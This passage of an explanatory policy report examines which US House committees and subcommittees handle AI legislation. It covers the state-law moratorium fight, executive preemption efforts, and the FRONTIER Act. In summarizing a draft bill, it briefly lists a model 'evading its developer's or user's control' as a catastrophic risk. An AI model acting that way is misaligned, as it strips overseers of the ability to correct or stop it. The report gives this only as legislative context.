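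Hudson wanted AI to have the light regulation that he credited for the internet's growth, and he worried about a "patchwork" of state rules. Guthrie warned that heavy regulation had taken Europe out of the AI race and that China would gain if the United States made the same mistake. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's transcript, Pickering cited some 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and said that a large company can pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules while a startup cannot. He also offered two precedents: in 1993 Congress stopped states from regulating wireless companies' rates and entry into the market, and in 1998 it temporarily barred taxes on internet access, a ban it eventually made permanent.

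Most of those bills will never become law, so the number overstates the burden on companies. The precedents were also narrower than the moratorium. One concerned taxes, and the 1993 law let states keep regulating other terms of wireless service, while the FCC remained in place as a federal regulator. Ramzanali preferred the example of railroads, where states banned unfair freight prices before Congress passed similar national protections. The moratorium would have removed state AI rules without supplying federal ones.

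The Democrats' case centered on that gap. Pallone said the House had voted to block state laws on election deepfakes and on AI in health care, housing and employment with no national bill ready. Matsui defended the states as places to test policy and said a ten-year freeze made no sense for a technology that changes so quickly. Forty state attorneys general, including Republicans, had made similar objections in a letter entered into the hearing record.

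Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, answered that states could still enforce general laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms, provided those laws did not single out AI. Pickering agreed. This was a fair reply to the claim that consumers would lose all protection, but some problems call for AI-specific rules. New York City, for example, regulates automated hiring tools. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her would have difficulty using a general discrimination law.

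The parties were closer on a national standard than their speeches suggested. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called separate local AI rules unworkable and wanted Congress to combine the best state ideas in one law. He objected to the moratorium's ten-year length, saying, "That is a ban. That is not a moratorium," and proposed a pause lasting only until the end of that Congress. Pickering said he agreed that sooner was better. A short deadline would have put pressure on Congress to write the federal rules, which it could have put off during a ten-year pause.

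### From the Senate to the White House

Under Senate rules, a budget bill can pass by simple majority, but its provisions must have more than an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on BEAD, the broadband grant program run by NTIA. The later version would add $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and require any state that took a share to stop enforcing its AI laws. Democrats warned that the wording might also put a state's original broadband grant at risk.

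Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee senator and former chair of the subcommittee, provided the deciding opposition. Her state had a new law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, abandoned it a day later, and joined Democrats in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

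After a second attempt in Congress failed that December, Trump tried to reach much the same result by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two of its main measures. The order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its planned networks. In a third measure, the order told the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

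The broadband condition gives the administration considerable leverage. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told an Energy and Commerce subcommittee in June 2026 that guidance on about $20 billion in delayed BEAD money would come that summer (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). The order's rationale is that conflicting AI rules could hold back the services that new networks are meant to carry. That connection is weak, and the administration would have to persuade a court that the 2021 broadband law allows a condition the Senate had just refused to enact. States may also take the money and contest the terms, as California did with its $1.4 billion grant, though that dispute concerns the state's net neutrality law (Johnson, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, 2026).

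The FCC's legal position looks even weaker. Its powers come from the Communications Act, which covers communication by wire and radio and does not mention AI models. The 2024 ruling against deference to agencies, which helped defeat net neutrality, would hurt the FCC here too. On November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws: the executive order, a White House framework for legislation, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that a law like Colorado's could be invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. The list did not include an FCC rule. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state law.

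Colorado, which Hudson had cited as a warning in 2025, replaced its AI law with a milder one in May 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the old law, which supporters of preemption can point to. But Colorado's governor had doubts about the law well before the lawsuits, and the legislature acted before any court ruled.

The leading House bill on the subject is now the FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act, Baeza Garcia reported in July 2026 in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would bar new state requirements for AI developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed to preserve any state law more protective than the federal one.

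## Which AI questions belong to other subcommittees?

The full committee generally divides AI questions among its subcommittees by the industry or agency involved. Its series of AI hearings in the fall of 2023 included the Communications and Technology Subcommittee's session on networks. The subcommittee responsible for consumer protection discussed data privacy on October 18, the energy subcommittee discussed the power grid on October 19, and the health subcommittee discussed medicine on November 29.

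### The other five subcommittees

The subjects that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce assigned in 2025 lead to much the same division.

| Subcommittee | Subjects and agencies that matter most for AI | AI questions that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Interstate commerce, consumer protection, consumer privacy, product liability, vehicle safety, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Chatbots, deceptive AI products, self-driving cars, general rules for AI companies |
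| Energy | Electricity generation, transmission, reliability and rates, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Power for data centers, AI in running the grid |
| Environment | Air emissions, drinking water, the Environmental Protection Agency | Data centers' water use and on-site generators |
| Health | Drugs and medical devices, health information technology, Medicare and Medicaid, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Diagnostic software, drug discovery, AI in coverage decisions |
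| Oversight and Investigations | Oversight and investigations across the full committee's subjects | Any of the above, but without bills |

The Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee can look into AI in any field the full committee covers, but another panel has to write any legislation. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) describes a hearing on December 17, 2025, at which John Joyce, the Pennsylvania physician who chairs the subcommittee, asked whether federal safeguards were adequate now that AI can help design proteins. The same tools could help someone design a pathogen, although that person would still have to make it, perhaps by ordering DNA from a synthesis company. One witness, Jassi Pannu, pointed out that the president had asked Congress in a May 2025 order to require screening of such DNA purchases. A bill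 to do that would most likely go to the Health Subcommittee.

Some of the subjects overlap. Five subcommittees list cybersecurity, but three of them have it only for a particular field: Energy for the power supply, Environment for industrial plants, and Health for health information technology. Communications and Technology and Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade both list it without limiting it to a field. An attack on a phone company clearly belongs to Communications and Technology, but the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is harder to place. Communications and Technology could cite its jurisdiction over CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, while Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade could argue that an AI developer is an ordinary business selling a product.

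Jurisdiction over privacy depends on who holds the data. If a carrier trained an AI model on call records, the issue would be "communications privacy," which the FCC would enforce. A chatbot company that trained on users' conversations would raise a "consumer privacy" issue for the FTC. Hospital records would fall to the Health Subcommittee, which covers the privacy of health information technology. A single national privacy law would cover all three areas.

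### An AI-voiced robocall

The Communications and Technology Subcommittee has its clearest claim to jurisdiction here, because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act is part of the Communications Act and the FCC enforces it. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, $6 million under a related ban on deceptive caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

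The FTC also regulates sales robocalls. It enforces a separate telemarketing rule under a 1994 law and runs the National Do Not Call Registry. Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade could therefore take up a bill on AI sales calls, particularly if the bill gave the FTC new powers. But the FTC generally cannot regulate phone companies when they act as common carriers, so a bill requiring carriers to block or trace calls would go to Communications and Technology.

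### A companion chatbot used by a child

Companion chatbots are built to act as a friend or romantic partner, and they remember details of a user's life between conversations. No federal statute deals specifically with children's use of these chatbots. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under the FTC Act, and it enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which generally requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor these products.

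Children's safety with chatbots is mainly the work of the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, chaired by Gus Bilirakis. On December 2, 2025, it held a hearing on 18 bills about children's safety online, and it sent them to the full committee nine days later. One of them, the SAFE Bots Act, would require chatbots to tell minors that they are talking to AI and to give information about crisis services to minors who bring up suicide. Another, the AWARE Act, would have the FTC produce educational material on chatbots for families and schools. The Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations also held a hearing on chatbots, on November 18, with two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher as witnesses.

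The Communications and Technology subcommittee would be involved if Congress wanted to settle whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's replies. But companies can face lawsuits over chatbots that don't raise that question. In Florida, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. The company's main defense was the First Amendment, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. Product liability falls under the Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade subcommittee.

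### A data center

A data center needs power, water and fiber, and a different subcommittee handles each. The Energy Subcommittee oversees FERC, which regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission under the Federal Power Act. States set most of the rates that customers pay. On June 5, 2025, one day after the Communications and Technology hearing on AI, the Energy Subcommittee marked up thirteen energy bills (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025). One of them, the GRID Power Act, would let grid operators prioritize power plants that can run on demand over others waiting to connect.

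On September 16, 2026, the House passed a bill that would require state utility regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need, the Associated Press reported. Under earlier federal laws of this kind, regulators have had to consider a standard but have been free to reject it. Still, the bill got further than any of the eleven AI bills that Saxena counted the next day.

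Questions about water belong to the Environment Subcommittee, which covers the Safe Drinking Water Act. Its chairman, Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, held a hearing on September 3, 2026, on renewing drinking water programs and on the demands that data centers place on water systems. According to his opening statement, published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one draft bill would renew the state revolving fund, the main source of federal investment in drinking water infrastructure. The subcommittee can thus help a town pay for a bigger treatment plant, but it has much less control over how much water a data center takes, since state law mostly decides that. The subcommittee also covers the Clean Air Act, which matters when a data center burns gas on site, as xAI's did in Memphis.

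That leaves fiber for Communications and Technology. The Communications Act lets the FCC override local rules that effectively keep a company from offering telecommunications service, and NTIA's grants help pay for some new lines. But a bill on the railroad crossings that Chip Pickering of INCOMPAS complained about would probably also involve the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which has jurisdiction over railroads.

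### An AI medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA regulates software that looks for tumors in a scan as a medical device. The Act defines a device largely by its intended use, so software can qualify even though it has no physical parts. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images.

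Developers often retrain AI, but a company normally needs new FDA clearance before making a significant change to a device. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, so that the company can make them without applying each time. The Health Subcommittee would handle any revision of that arrangement.

The Health Subcommittee held a hearing on AI in health care on September 3, 2025. The hearing covered the use of AI in deciding what insurance will cover, as well as in devices. Democrats criticized a planned Medicare pilot that would use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. Medicare is also in the subcommittee's jurisdiction, although Energy and Commerce shares responsibility for the program with the Ways and Means Committee.

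What a company claims about its product can also change which subcommittee handles it. A chatbot sold as a companion is mainly a consumer product, but if the company says it treats depression, it may be a medical device, which would involve the FDA and the Health Subcommittee.

### Rules for the most advanced models

Bills on the most capable "frontier" models are harder to assign to a subcommittee because the models' risks do not come from a single industry. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the main House attempt, began as a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. It covered models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with more than $50 million in annual revenue would fall under the law, and one with more than $500 million would be a "large frontier developer" with further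 duties.

The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to result from the model helping to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers would publish a framework for assessing and managing such risks, and licensed outside organizations would audit them. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

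An auditor would find it difficult to apply this draft, which treated a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. There is no accepted way to compare the value of, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic, and the developer would know far more than the auditor about both.

Preemption attracted the most opposition. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office identified California's law on disclosing training data as one that the draft would displace. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. The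 sponsors answered that safety rules for frontier models belong at the federal level and that state attorneys general would still help enforce them.

The draft's sponsors never introduced it in that form, so the Speaker did not have to refer it to a committee. Instead, they introduced its frontier rules separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and has an under secretary of commerce write rules, license auditors and review incident reports, which state attorneys general could choose to receive. The new version also ties coverage to a company's spending on AI research and development. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said this would spare startups (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026).

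The Speaker referred the bill to Energy and Commerce and also to the Science Committee. Its official title describes federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce," which closely matches the first item on the Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee's list of subjects. That subcommittee also handles Commerce Department matters connected with its subjects. The only matching item on the Communications and Technology list is "technology generally." Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade was also the first of the two to take up general AI regulation, at a hearing on May 21, 2025, the day before the House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The bill is therefore more likely to go there, unless the full committee's chair sends it to both subcommittees or keeps it at the full committee.

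That choice does not seem to have mattered yet. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action after the referral as of September 9, and no subcommittee appears to have held a hearing on the bill or marked it up by early December. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new Congress convenes on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Four of the six sit on Energy and Commerce, which should help if they do.

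### The Science and Judiciary committees

The eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer seem to have come from the House Science Committee, not Energy and Commerce. The Science Committee reported ten of them on June 25, 2026, eight unanimously and two by 34 to 1. The eleventh was probably the USA Act, on international technical standards for AI and other technologies. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026) lists that bill on the agenda for a July 21 markup.

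The Science Committee has jurisdiction over the National Science Foundation, which funds research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. All ten June bills work through one or both of those agencies or through shared research facilities. For instance, they would create a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems and give researchers access to computing power that universities cannot easily afford. One bill would write into law the federal center that evaluates advanced AI, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

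Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the center bill would authorize $20 million a year, while Congress provided at most $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment while members worked on the figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said in a statement from her office that she hoped the House would take up the ten bills before this Congress ends.

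These programs are voluntary, which helps explain the near-unanimous votes and marks the limit of the Science Committee's authority. The committee can ask NIST to write a guideline for testing AI models, but a law requiring private companies to follow it would regulate commerce and therefore involve Energy and Commerce. The FRONTIER Act has both kinds of provisions, so it went to both committees.

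The Judiciary Committee handles copyright, antitrust, criminal law and the courts. It would therefore handle a bill on whether developers may train models on copyrighted books, or on a new crime of using AI to impersonate a federal official, which the June draft also addressed. One of its subcommittees has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026) contains that subcommittee's September 2025 hearing on a national AI strategy, subtitled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", a criticism of state regulation. Judiciary thus competes with Energy and Commerce on preemption as well.

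### "Both sides of the data center"

Pickering told the Communications and Technology Subcommittee in June 2025 that Energy and Commerce was the only committee "on both sides of the data center." He had a good case on physical infrastructure. The full committee covers the electricity that goes in, the communications that come out, and the local water supply, so it can address several of the main obstacles to data center construction in one legislative package. But other committees also have a role in infrastructure. One of the Science Committee's ten bills would have NIST improve how the government measures data centers' energy and water use.

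Matsui has said that AI fits no single committee, and the House's referrals of broad AI bills support her view. According to congress.wiki, one such bill, which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in September 2025, went to the Science Committee and eleven others, including Armed Services and Veterans' Affairs. PYMNTS (2026) noted that several committees would each have to consider their own sections of a wide-ranging bill from Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and that little time remained this year. Committees can waive consideration of a bill, and often do to help it advance, but its sponsors have to negotiate each waiver.

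Pickering was also describing the full committee. Communications and Technology has only one side of the data center, the side with the fiber.
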